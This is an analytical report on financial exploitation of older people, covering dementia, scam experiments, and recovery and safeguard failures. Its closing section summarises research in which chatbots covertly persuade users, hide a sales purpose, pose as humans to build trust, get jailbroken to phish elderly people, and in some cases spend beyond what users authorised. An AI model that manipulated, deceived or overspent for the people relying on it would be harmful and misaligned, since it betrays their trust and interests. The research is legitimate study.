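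Rush University describes a study in which its researchers measured scam awareness in 935 older people without dementia and followed them over time. About 16% developed Alzheimer's dementia, and each extra point on the scale, meaning worse awareness, was associated with a 56% higher risk (95% confidence interval 21% to 101%), according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Poor scam awareness may be associated with increased risk of dementia* (2019). Boyle, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended this work to 1,092 people, followed for an average of five years, in *Scam susceptibility is associated with a markedly accelerated onset of Alzheimer's disease*. They found that dementia began earlier in people who were more susceptible to scams.

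Dementia may make people easier to scam by affecting their judgement before ordinary tests detect it. This is more likely than being easy to scam causing dementia. Some victims with normal test scores may therefore already be in the early stages of the disease, as Mrs Gurney may have been when her doctor found her of sound mind.

*Vulnerability of Older Adults to Government Impersonation Scams* tested what people do when a plausible stranger calls, which a questionnaire cannot show. In late 2021, the researchers invented a government agency, the US Retirement Protection Task Force. They sent letters to 644 Rush volunteers, whose average age was 86, and telephoned each of them up to twice. The caller said there had been suspicious activity on a file connected with the person's Social Security and Medicare benefits, and asked for personal details. The volunteers did not know it was an experiment.

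About two-thirds never spoke to the caller. Another 15% spoke but were suspicious, and 16% raised no doubts, confirmed personal information, or gave it. Nearly 5% of the whole sample gave the last four digits of their Social Security number. The published counts also allow a comparison of people with and without dementia.

| Group | Never spoke to the caller | Spoke but were suspicious | Were taken in |
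|---|---|---|---|
| With dementia (82 people) | 63 (77%) | 4 (5%) | 15 (18%) |
| Without dementia (562 people) | 378 (67%) | 93 (17%) | 91 (16%) |

Dementia made little difference to the overall chance of being deceived, because people with dementia were less likely to speak to the caller. Among those who did, the caller deceived 15 of the 19 people with dementia (79%) and 91 of the 184 without it (49%). Nineteen people is a small sample, and people who answer the phone may differ from those who do not. Even so, the figures suggest that weaker cognition is more dangerous once a conversation begins, and that owners whom strangers cannot easily reach are partly protected from them, though not from a carer or a son who lives in the house.

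Of the 106 people taken in, 91 did not have dementia. Poor awareness of scams most clearly distinguished the people taken in from the rest. When the researchers left out everyone with dementia, the differences in general cognition and financial knowledge were no longer statistically significant, but the difference in scam awareness remained. The experiment used an agency nobody had heard of, a caller who applied no pressure and a well-educated group of volunteers. A professional scammer might do considerably better. But confirming an address is easier than sending money, so some of these people might have stopped before paying.

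*An Examination of the Motives for Attributing and Interpreting Deception* suggests what may go wrong when someone lies to an impaired owner. In an imagined task, 76 patients with mild memory impairment had a partner who could lie to earn more at their expense. The patients could tell that something was wrong, but tended not to look for information that would confirm it. The comparison group was 55 highly educated young adults, so age or education may explain part of the difference. If the finding is right, a warning that makes an impaired owner suspicious may achieve little unless someone else checks the facts.

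*Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* similarly links susceptibility to fake emails to lower cognition and to a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. It also cites a study in which people with weaker executive function, the skills used for planning and self-control, were worse at detecting deception, especially after 80. A study in Japan by Ueno, Daiku and colleagues (2021), *Mild Cognitive Decline Is a Risk Factor for Scam Vulnerability*, links even mild decline to vulnerability to scams.

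Comparisons by age alone are less consistent, and age is a poor stand-in for cognition. *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which older people were more likely than younger ones to click on a phishing link. But *Age differences in trust and fraud* (Yang, Zhang and Yu, 2024) concludes that researchers have not agreed on whether older people are more often victims of fraud.

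Deng and colleagues' own experiment shows that knowledge affects vulnerability to fraud separately from cognition. They gave 144 older adults in China either reading material about online fraud or practice with simulated cases, in which they played a target or advised one. Those who practised were better at spotting the signs of fraud afterwards than those who only read, though the groups no longer differed at a later follow-up. A short exercise could not have changed underlying cognition, so some of the vulnerability must come from not knowing the tricks.

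### Loneliness, dependence and victims with intact minds

The evidence on loneliness is mixed. In the fake-agency experiment, people who were taken in were no lonelier than the others and had similar social networks. But DeLiema, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Reported Fraud Versus Observed Victimization Incidents*, surveyed 934 known victims of mass-marketing scams and found that lonelier victims had more incidents. So did those who answered unknown callers, opened all their post, bought lottery tickets or liked financial risks.

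Both results could be right. Everyone in DeLiema's sample had already been a victim, so loneliness may matter less for the first scam than for what follows. A lonely person may keep talking to a friendly caller, and one payment can put the victim's name on other scammers' lists. Loneliness could also result from being defrauded, if victims are ashamed and withdraw from their families.

Living with someone appears to give some protection. Two years before a dementia diagnosis, credit scores had fallen by 4.1 points among single people and 2.2 points among those in couples. A spouse can notice an overdue bill or take over the banking. But couples still missed more payments as a diagnosis approached, and Li and colleagues found that marriage did not by itself reduce the loss of wealth. The spouse may be equally frail, or may never have handled the money.

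Some surveys link physical dependence with higher odds of financial abuse, but its effect is harder to separate from that of weaker cognition because the same disease often causes both. Li and colleagues also checked heart disease, lung disease and arthritis, which can all leave someone needing help, and found no comparable loss of wealth in the years around their onset. Dependence alone therefore does not seem to reduce household wealth as approaching dementia does, although a survey of total wealth could easily miss a carer taking $3,000.

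Dementia can be a serious risk factor for fraud even though most victims do not have it. About 11% of Americans aged 65 or over have dementia. If it doubled the chance of being defrauded, people with dementia would still make up only about a fifth of victims, and prevention aimed only at them would miss the rest. Many victims without dementia lost money for ordinary reasons, such as a convincing story, a hurried decision or a tempting return.

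### How loss varies with the size of the decline

Several studies show that larger declines go with larger losses. In the credit records, the extra chance of a missed payment grew by 0.2 percentage points between five and three years before diagnosis, and by more than twice as much in the final year. But these researchers measured time before diagnosis rather than cognition. Cognition usually declines faster as dementia approaches, so the faster rise in missed payments does not show that each further step of decline does more damage than the last.

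Li and colleagues come closest to a direct estimate. When the estimated probability that a person's cognition was normal fell by one percentage point, household wealth was lower by 0.68% of its starting value six years later and by 1.26% after eight years. In the dementia group, this probability fell by 28 points between eight and six years before onset, which implies a loss of 19% by onset and 35% two years after it. But they assume that every point has the same effect, so their model cannot detect a threshold or a stage where losses level off. The model is also slightly unstable mathematically, so its predictions become less reliable further ahead.

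Mazzonna and Peracchi did allow for an uneven relationship, by dividing people into five groups according to how much their memory scores had changed. Wealth fared worst in the group with the largest drops. Awareness of the decline made a difference only among those with the larger drops. Together with the Rush results for people with no impairment, this suggests that risk starts to rise within the range doctors consider normal.

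The pattern does not hold for severe impairment. People with dementia were hardly more likely than others to be taken in by the fake agency, because fewer of them spoke to the caller. Missed payments became less common several years after diagnosis, when the disease would have been more advanced, probably because relatives had taken over the finances. By then the person's own ability matters less than the honesty and competence of whoever manages the money.

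The evidence for a dose-response relationship is therefore strongest from subtle decline to about the time of diagnosis. Over that range, losses rise steadily, but most people keep most of their wealth. We cannot extrapolate to much larger gaps in ability, because these researchers compared owners with their younger selves or with other older people. None of them measured how capable the other party to the deal was, so we do not know whether an owner with mild impairment loses more to a brilliant adviser than to a mediocre one.

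## Evaluations of safeguards: why detection and recovery fail

To recover stolen money, an owner usually has to notice the loss, admit it and report it. An authority then has to reach the money before the thief moves or spends it. Cases fail at each of these stages. The evidence favours stopping a payment, or making a bank refund it, over pursuing the money afterwards.

### From the first loss to a report

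Many victims do not know that anything is wrong. In Operation Level Up, federal agents look for victims of cryptocurrency investment scams and warn them. Agents notified 3,780 people of all ages in 2025, and 78% had not realised that they were being scammed, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026). The share is probably lower among fraud victims in general, because agents were looking for people who might still be paying. But a fake trading platform can show a growing balance for months, so its victims see no loss until they try to withdraw.

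Thefts by a relative can stay hidden longer, especially if the owner has stopped reading bank statements. About three-quarters of people with severe memory loss in Mazzonna and Peracchi's study said their memory was no worse than before. Owners like these see little reason to ask anyone to check their accounts.

Owners who do notice a theft may tell nobody. According to AARP, some don't report the crime because they are embarrassed or assume the money is gone for good. Reporting is riskier for an owner who depends on the thief. If a daughter takes $300 a month but also cooks and drives her mother to the doctor, the mother could lose her care and perhaps her home by reporting her.

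Reporting a loss can also lead others to question the owner's mental capacity. Children who learn that their father sent $20,000 to a scammer may want to take over his accounts, and in a serious case a court may appoint a guardian. He therefore has a reason to hide the loss even if he can still manage his money.

Impaired victims who come forward are often weak witnesses. A prosecutor may have to show that the owner did not agree to a payment, and the owner may be the only witness besides the suspect. Someone with dementia may forget the payment, give two different accounts of it, or accept the suspect's claim that it was a gift. The defence can then cite the memory problems that made the theft easy as a reason to doubt the victim's testimony. Other victims die before the trial, as Mrs Astor did.

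The New York estimate that one case in 44 reaches an agency comes from *Under the Radar* (2011), by Lifespan of Greater Rochester, Weill Cornell Medical Center and the New York City Department for the Aging. The researchers telephoned 4,156 people aged 60 or over. They also asked police forces, prosecutors, social services and other programmes how many victims they had served in 2008. The survey found 42.1 victims of financial exploitation per 1,000 older people in a year, while the agencies recorded 0.96 per 1,000. At those rates, the state's roughly 3.5 million older residents would include nearly 150,000 victims, with approximately 3,400 known to agencies.

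The gap was smaller for physical and sexual abuse (20 to one) and for emotional abuse (12 to one), perhaps partly because doctors and neighbours can see bruises but rarely see bank statements.

The ratio of 44 to one is approximate. Some agencies could not extract the figures from their records, which makes the gap look too wide. But the social services data included abuse by strangers, which the survey left out, and this makes the gap look too narrow. The survey also did not report the value of what people had lost, according to *The New York State Cost of Financial Exploitation Study* (2016). Many of the hidden cases may be small thefts that few people would report to the police.

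A later analysis of the same interviews, described in Medical Xpress (2014), put the annual rate of exploitation at 2.7%. At that rate, about one case in 28 reached an agency. *Under the Radar* also cites two older national studies in which around one case in five or six was reported, though one of them covered all kinds of abuse. Even by the highest of these estimates, about four in five cases go unreported.

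### Investigation, prosecution and freezing

Banks and other financial firms filed 35,000 reports of suspected elder exploitation in 2014 and 194,000 in 2023, though some of these suspicions may have been unfounded (Congressional Research Service, 2024). A report alerts the authorities but does not stop the payment. *Deputizing Financial Institutions to Fight Elder Abuse* (Carlin, Umar and Yi, 2022) says that reporting alone did little to limit losses, because the money was often hard to recover by the time anyone investigated.

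Federal prosecutors bring few cases compared with the number of reports. The Department of Justice (2025) counted 283 criminal and civil actions over elder fraud and abuse in the year to June 2025. The 608 defendants were accused of stealing, or trying to steal, $2.36 billion from just over a million people. The department had brought slightly more actions the previous year, but these involved less than $700 million and about 225,000 victims, according to the Congressional Research Service. A few very large schemes therefore probably account for much of the 2025 total. The average loss was only about $2,300 per victim, so these cases may be quite different from the ones that ruin people. The federal figures also leave out state and local prosecutions, which is how thefts by relatives and carers are usually prosecuted.

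Investigators may arrest suspects without recovering the victims' money. In December 2025 Indian investigators, working with the FBI, raided a call centre in Noida and arrested six people over scams in which more than 600 Americans had reported losing over $48.7 million. Some of the money had moved through cryptocurrency and bank transfers, and investigators were still trying to trace it.

The FBI's fastest remedy is a process called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. When a victim reports a fraudulent transfer, the FBI asks the receiving bank to freeze the money, and it can follow the money to a second account if it has the details. The results for older victims in 2025 were as follows:

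| People aged 60 or over, 2025 | Number of cases | Amount | Share of reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses reported to the FBI | 201,266 | $7.748 billion | 100% |
| Losses the FBI tried to freeze | 642 | $65.4 million | 0.84% |
| Money frozen | not given | $32.9 million | 0.42% |

The FBI froze half of the money it pursued but less than half of 1% of the money that older people reported losing. Neither figure measures how much a typical victim recovers. In the 642 cases, the victim had probably reported quickly and the FBI could probably identify the receiving account, so it would have had much less success with the rest. The $7.7 billion in reported losses includes $4.3 billion involving cryptocurrency, which banks often cannot freeze. Banks and local police can also stop transfers without the FBI, so the total amount frozen was probably higher. Frozen money must still be returned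 to its owner, which can take time if the account holds money from several victims.

The FBI froze 50% of the money in cases involving older victims and about 59% in other cases. The other cases were also larger, averaging around $337,000 compared with $102,000. Many were probably frauds against businesses, whose staff may check accounts every day and notice a bad payment sooner than a retired person would.

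### Refunds in the United States and Britain

If nobody freezes the money in time, the owner needs somebody else to repay it. The FTC returned $311 million to consumers of all ages in the year to September 2025, or about 2% of the $12.7 billion in fraud losses reported in 2024, though the refunds often relate to older cases. Many scammers are anonymous or abroad, so refunds tend to come from companies that American courts can reach. The payment processor Paddle agreed to pay $5 million for refunds to settle charges that it had helped overseas technical-support schemes collect money. Walmart paid $10 million over charges that it had let scammers use its money-transfer service.

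The Supreme Court made such refunds harder to win in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). For decades the FTC had asked federal courts to order repayment under a section of the FTC Act that allows injunctions. The case concerned a payday-lending business that had been ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices held unanimously that this section lets a court stop an unlawful practice but not order the company to repay its customers. The FTC can still seek refunds from a company that has broken one of the agency's specific rules, or after a slower administrative case. A 2024 rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies lets it seek money from impostors, but it can recover money only if it finds them and they still have some.

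Victims can also ask their own bank for a refund. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, a 1978 federal law, limits customers' losses from unauthorised electronic payments if they report them promptly. If a thief uses stolen login details to move $20,000 out of a customer's account, the bank must usually refund most or all of it. But if the thief persuades the customer to send the money, the transfer is authorised and the law gives no right to a refund. Wire transfers mostly fall under separate rules, which give deceived customers little more help.

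The American rule also gives owners little protection against theft by people they trust. Suppose a widow gives her grandson her bank card and PIN to buy groceries, and he withdraws $2,000 for himself. The law generally treats that withdrawal as authorised, because she gave him the card and had not told the bank that he was no longer allowed to use it. The Congressional Research Service discusses a bill on transfers that customers authorise because of fraud, but it would not necessarily help her.

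Since October 2024, Britain has gone further by requiring banks to refund customers who were tricked into making a transfer between UK accounts, unless the customer was grossly negligent. The limit is £85,000, though banks may choose to pay more, according to Credit Connect's *£66m returned to APP scam victims* (2025). The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives the receiving bank a reason to close scammers' accounts. The exception for gross negligence does not apply to customers whose vulnerability, for example from dementia, affected their ability to protect themselves.

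Banks returned about £173 million in the scheme's first year, or 88% of the money lost in covered claims, according to The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year*. The industry body UK Finance had reported 65% for personal accounts in 2024, but the figures are not directly comparable. The Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees the scheme, found that the refund rate was 88% in the first nine months, up from 66% in the same months a year earlier. Firms settled 84% of claims within five days.

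These rates leave out victims who never claimed and claims outside the scheme. Of about 109,000 claims in the first six months, 77,000 were eligible. Judging by the refunds, the average eligible claim was around £1,000, far less than the losses that ruin people. A retired person who sends £250,000 to a fake investment firm could lose £165,000 even if the bank pays the full amount the rules require.

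It is less clear whether the policy prevents fraud. Claims fell by around 15% between the two nine-month periods, and the regulator credits firms with stopping more bad payments. But there was no comparison group, and criminals may have switched to cryptocurrency, cards or foreign accounts. Which?'s *New bank transfer fraud refund scheme sees 86% of losses refunded* reported that an independent review would begin in October 2025.

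A refund also leaves the stolen money with the thief. The victim keeps their wealth because the banks bear the loss, and the banks can pass the cost on to other customers. The scheme would not have protected Mr Pritler, whose neighbour was not running a scam, and it would not have reversed the sale of Mrs Gurney's house.

### Recovery scams

People who cannot get their money back are good targets for a second fraud. In a recovery scam, someone posing as a lawyer, a recovery firm or a government official offers to retrieve the lost money, usually for a fee. Some scammers have posed as the FBI's complaint centre.

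In 2025, 2,529 people aged 60 or over complained to the FBI about recovery scams involving cryptocurrency. They reported losing $540.5 million, or about $214,000 each, but we cannot tell how much of this the recovery scams took, because the total may include the earlier losses the victims were trying to recover. For example, if a woman loses $200,000 to a fake investment and then pays a fake lawyer $14,000 to recover it, her complaint could add $214,000 to the total.

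Scammers know that a past victim has paid once, and the victim may be hiding the first loss from relatives who would recognise the second scam. Official help is slow, which makes an offer to recover the money quickly more tempting. Fake recovery offers also make real help harder to trust. An FBI agent who phones to warn someone about a fraudulent investment can sound much like the fake government caller in the Rush experiment, so an owner who cannot tell them apart needs someone else to check.

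### Advisers and bank staff who can intervene

The evidence is better for safeguards that act before the money leaves. In 2016 the association of state securities regulators approved a model law for investment advisers and brokers. Until then, an adviser who saw a confused client emptying an account could report it to the Treasury, but privacy laws made it difficult to call the client's family.

The Model Act let advisers contact a person the client trusted and delay a suspicious payment for 15 to 25 days while the firm investigated and informed the authorities. It did not require them to do either, and it offered no reward for acting. Thirty states had similar provisions by 2020, and the number later reached 36, according to Financial Planning's *Financial professionals have slowed the growth of elder fraud cases*.

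Carlin and colleagues compared counties before and after their state adopted such a law, using counties in other states as a control. Adoption reduced financial firms' reports of elder exploitation by 0.186 per county per month, or 14% of the average. The reduction grew from 9% of the average after one year to 23% after two, perhaps because firms needed time to train staff and collect the names of trusted contacts. These reductions are relative to the control counties, since reports were rising nationwide. Umar told Financial Planning that they rose more slowly in the states with the laws.

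Reports can fall without any fall in exploitation, for example when an adviser calls a client's son and clears up a misunderstanding. The researchers therefore also looked at police records of financial crimes that had caused a loss. They compared victims over 65 with victims aged 50 to 64 in the same state and month. Crimes against the older group fell by 3.9% of the average after one year and 7.2% after two, relative to the younger group. The fall was greater for crimes involving more than about $700.

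After the laws, reports from banks fell but reports from money-transfer firms did not. Bank reports more often concern relatives and carers, whereas money-transfer firms rarely employ advisers and mostly report overseas scams. A general change in crime or reporting would not easily explain the different trends, so the laws probably prevented some exploitation. However, some states started to require reports to adult protective services at the same time, which may have contributed to the fall. A relative who could no longer access the investment account might also have turned to the owner's cash or house.

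The laws helped most where older people were isolated, which the researchers measured using Facebook friendships and the number of religious congregations. This supports the idea that isolation is one cause of the losses. An adviser, as an outside observer, may do some of what an attentive relative would otherwise do.

Brokers across the United States have had similar powers since February 2018 under two rules from FINRA, the industry body that regulates them. One requires brokers to make reasonable efforts to obtain the name of a trusted contact. The other allows them to hold a suspicious payment for up to fifteen days, or longer if a regulator or court agrees (Rininger, 2023). Both rules took effect nationwide on the same day, so researchers cannot compare states with and without them.

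A trusted contact can give information but, unlike an agent with a power of attorney, gains no control over the money. The head of Alabama's securities division told Carlin and colleagues that nine cases in ten are handled by calling the contact, with a hold as the last resort. But the owner chooses the contact and may choose the abuser. George Ferrara might well have named the nephew who took his money. An adviser can decide not to call a contact who seems to be the abuser, but has to suspect that person first.

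Bank cashiers see many payments that advisers never handle, but only five of the thirty states had extended the new powers to all financial institutions. Training may help cashiers even without new powers. AARP created an online course called BankSafe, and Virginia Tech researchers tested it with 1,816 employees at 82 banks and credit unions. According to AARP (2019), each trained employee saved customers an average of $865 over six months, compared with $70 for each employee in the control group.

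That twelvefold difference depends heavily on one case. Next Avenue's *The Elder Fraud Prevention Program That Works* reports that trained staff saved nearly $1 million and that one customer avoided losing $500,000. If a trained employee handled that case, as the article implies, the trained group's average without it would be only about $380, still more than five times the control group's. Trained staff also reported suspected exploitation about four times as often, which one large case cannot explain, though some of the extra reports may have been false alarms. A larger trial without AARP's involvement would give a more reliable estimate.

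Most American safeguards are still voluntary for firms. Federal and state regulators issued a joint statement on elder exploitation in December 2024, but it created no new requirements, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2024).

### Protection and autonomy

Advocates want lawmakers to give bankers and advisers more power to intervene, according to The Daily Upside's *Can Advisors Do More to Combat Elder Financial Abuse?*. That power would also let them delay payments that an owner really wants to make. Suppose a bank reviews 10,000 unusual payments by older customers, 100 of which involve exploitation. If staff stop 80 of those and mistakenly stop 5% of the rest, they will delay 495 legitimate payments, and about six out of seven holds will be mistakes. A two-week delay could make a customer lose a house they were buying, and even brief questioning at the counter can humiliate someone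 who is competent.

The American laws do not seem to have caused much trouble of this kind so far. Rice Business' *The Front Line Against Elder Financial Abuse* reports that states with the new powers saw no rise in customers' complaints about advisers or in regulators' cases against them. Complaints could miss some of the harm, though, because an annoyed client may move to another firm instead.

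Safeguards also differ in how much control they take from the owner. A warning leaves the decision with the owner, a hold suspends it for a few weeks, and a guardianship can remove it for life. Refunds take no control from the owner, but they come only after the loss.

Warnings can work well. The FBI estimates that Operation Level Up saved the people it contacted in 2025 about $226 million, or $60,000 each. One woman it contacted was about to sell her house to invest $500,000 in a scam. The estimate depends on assumptions about how much more each victim would have sent, but it suggests that many people will stop once somebody credible shows them what is happening. There is little reason to take financial decisions away from these owners.

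Someone with dementia may forget the warning by the evening, or a carer may persuade them to ignore it. A short hold is easier to justify for such an owner, particularly if someone outside the firm reviews it. The cases in between are harder, such as the Idaho widow who understood her lawyer's concern about undue influence and rejected it. A rule strict enough to protect everyone in her position would also overrule many people who had made up their own minds.

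### Who does the protecting

The safeguards with the best results all rely on someone other than the owner to check the payment or absorb the loss. These third parties are not impaired, and they often have information and powers that the abuser lacks. A bank can compare a payment with years of account history, and the FBI can link complaints from people who have never met.

In an FBI case from March 2025, an older buyer in Missouri received a false email about a property purchase, with instructions to wire more than $1.3 million to an account chosen by a criminal. The FBI got the money frozen. The next month, a city government office in Oregon reported losing more than $6 million to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank checked the payment with the city's bank, which recalled it. The city's staff presumably had no cognitive impairment, but they fell for the same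 kind of trick as the retired buyer, and both victims needed a third party who knew about the account.

A third party without enough authority may achieve little. In August 2025, some home buyers sent more than $449,000 to someone posing as their lawyers. Their real lawyers tried to contact the receiving bank without success. When the FBI asked for a freeze, the bank reported that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

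Protectors also need a reason to use their powers well. British banks have one because they must reimburse victims for many of the scams they miss, while American advisers usually face no penalty for doing nothing. A disloyal protector can be worse than none, as when April Parks, a professional guardian, exploited her own wards.

In all these evaluations, the protectors were about as capable as the people they were trying to stop. A trained cashier can question a nephew's story, and an investigator can work out where a scammer sent the money. If the taker could also deceive the cashier, the trusted contact and the bank's fraud team, the owner could only sue, and would need a lawyer and a judge the taker could not mislead.

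## Experiments with AI on the other side of the deal

Experiments with AI systems can vary the other party to a deal, which the cohort studies of cognition could not. Most participants are ordinary adults, so dementia is unlikely to explain why they do badly. The stakes are small because researchers cannot ethically take people's savings.

### Persuading people to give or spend

The clearest result with real money comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and, after a short text conversation, could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Some talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional canvassers, without being told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the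 same charity, and they earned £140 an hour, with cash prizes for the most persuasive.

The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6p compared with the control group, while the AI raised it by 21.3p, more than three times as much. The AI persuaded more people to donate and got larger sums from those who did. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no remaining effect from either kind of conversation. But an owner who had been persuaded to give away a house would not get it back just because the persuasion had worn off.

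The team's earlier experiments, on political opinions, suggest why the AI did so well. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in under a second, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Its advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it could make, about 37 per conversation without those limits and 12 with them. Listeners were also poor at telling true claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied.

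An owner may therefore be outmatched even by an AI that argues no better than a skilled person, because it produces claims faster than anyone can check them. The researchers did not slow the AI down in the donation experiment, so something else may explain that result. The AI's advantage on political questions held in 45 of 49 subgroups and was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. The participants were adults who signed up for online studies, so we cannot tell how people with dementia would respond.

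These conversations took place only because the researchers paid people to have them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. A single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points, and users had no money at stake in either case.

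The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade anyone, since 40% of the group never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics. If those people were unaffected, the effect on the others would still be only about 1.7 points. The chatbot's arguments were also brief asides, which probably weakened them. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Opinions moved nearly half as far as in the open conversation about basic income, and some of the change remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics differ, but a biased chatbot seems to have much more influence once the user is discussing the subject it is biased about.

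In the Rush fake-agency experiment, people with dementia were partly protected in a similar way, because fewer of them spoke to the caller. Buyers don't have this protection, since they start the conversation and raise the subject themselves.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". When people used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about the 20% expected by chance. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% chose one. Putting the sponsored books first in the chatbot's list without promoting them had little effect, so the increase came mainly from the conversation.

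Warning people in advance and labelling the sponsored books lowered the share who chose one only to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Instructing the chatbot to hide its purpose made its sales pitch less effective than an open one, but far harder to notice. Under those instructions, 40.7% chose a sponsored book and only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

It is less clear that anyone lost out. Participants could exchange their book for $1, and those the chatbot had steered kept theirs about as often as the others. Even after learning about the promotion, most who had kept their book did not change their minds. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so those books were presumably no worse on average than the rest. But a company would promote whatever earned it the most, and the buyer of an overpriced annuity could lose far more than $1.

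### Phishing and long scams

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, found that 12 of 108 older volunteers (11%) clicked on a link in AI-written phishing emails, though none of them lost money. The study had no human-written emails or younger participants for comparison, so it cannot show whether the AI or the volunteers' age made a difference.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) directly compared AI and human operators in a small experiment on scams that build trust over time. For a week, 22 people, mostly from a university, exchanged messages with one human and one AI system, believing both were human. Each partner eventually asked them to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI compared with 18% for the human.

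That is a difference of only about six people. The two partners also recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles, and some participants may simply have preferred the productivity app. The human operators were not professional scammers, who might have done better. The evidence on trust is stronger because every participant rated both partners. They trusted the AI significantly more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Several described it as attentive and kind.

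AI may increase losses more by making scams cheaper to run than by being more persuasive. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds in Southeast Asia. In one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and gained their trust, and senior staff then took the money. If AI did most of the work of finding victims and gaining their trust, scammers could approach many more people without hiring anyone. Losses could then rise several times even if the AI was no better than a human at deceiving each victim.

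The same change could put people with less money at greater risk. A human scammer has to choose who is worth weeks of attention, and so has reason to prefer people with a lot of money. With cheap AI, it might be worth spending a month befriending someone with $3,000 in savings.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

A more capable party can also come out ahead without deceiving anyone. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents bought and sold the belongings of 69 of the company's employees, who each had $100 to spend. The agents negotiated without consulting the employees. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. Two used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its leading model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of being represented by Opus or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.

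For the same item, a seller with Opus received $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. Items sold for about $20 on average, so the weaker agent cost sellers about 13% of the price and buyers about 12%. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so users could not easily make up for a weaker model with better instructions.

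The employees did not seem to notice the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank the results of all four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance.

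However, nobody lost money to a stronger agent, because goods changed hands only in one of the markets where everyone had Opus. The employees did not know which market was real until after the survey. They had all volunteered and worked for an AI company, so they may have been unusually willing to trust an agent.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) simulated larger transactions, including sales of cars and houses. It compared deals between two copies of a strong model, DeepSeek-R1, with deals in which one side used a weaker model. Weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more, and weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less. The models were up to about two years apart, and the comparison used only the 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. Some weak agents also spent more than their users had authorised, the worst in almost 12% of cases.

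The larger losses for sellers could matter to older owners, many of whom sell a house late in life. At the court's valuation, a 14% loss on Mrs Gurney's house would have been about £27,000, less than a quarter of what she lost by selling to Doherty. Her trust in him and her likely dementia may therefore have cost her much more than poor bargaining would have.

Small disadvantages in negotiation can still add up, and the losses would not appear in fraud statistics. Suppose an owner negotiates deals worth 5% of their wealth each year and does 12% worse in each because the other side has a better agent. They would lose 0.6% of their wealth a year, more than four times the highest estimate of what older Americans as a group lose to exploitation. With a 2% disadvantage, they would lose 0.1% a year.

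A more capable AI model does not always get its user a better deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining and found that a more capable buyer did not necessarily get a larger share, because stronger models tended to agree to more even splits. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had 216 people and several leading AI models play the same bargaining games. People and AI models made similar total gains within their own groups. The AI models made cautious offers and conceded readily, while specialised statistical programs gained the most by making aggressive offers that others often rejected.

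This restraint may come from how developers train the models rather than from a limit on their ability. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) attributes poor concessions to training that rewards politeness and cooperation, and describes work on AI sellers that get more out of buyers. A company that profits from each sale has an obvious reason to build such sellers. But harsher agents may not always win. Walsh, writing for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a tournament in which warm AI negotiators tended to do better, while aggressive ones sometimes got good terms but more often failed to reach a deal. Warmth helps owners only if it comes with fair prices, and Gressel's participants liked the warmth of the AI that deceived them.

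People may protect themselves by treating AI less generously. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) put 2,234 people into groups of three to divide points for small cash bonuses. Some players were labeled as AI on screen, although all were human. In mixed groups, the supposed AI players earned about 18% less than the others, mostly because they received smaller shares of the deals they joined. If people bargain this hard with real AI systems, they could offset some of the systems' advantage.

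But the penalty was about as large when the screen said the AI was acting for a human. An older person who used an AI agent to avoid being outmatched might therefore receive worse offers. Suspicion also works only when people know they are dealing with an AI and know what to do about it. The warning in the bookshop experiment gave shoppers that knowledge, but most still chose a sponsored book.

| Experiment | What participants could lose | Difference between the two sides | Who took part |
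|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, donations | Up to £1 | AI raised over three times as much as professional canvassers | Adults of any age |
| Velez and colleagues | No money | Difference in ability not measured | Registered voters |
| Salvi and colleagues | A book or $1 | Difference in ability not measured | Regular readers of e-books |
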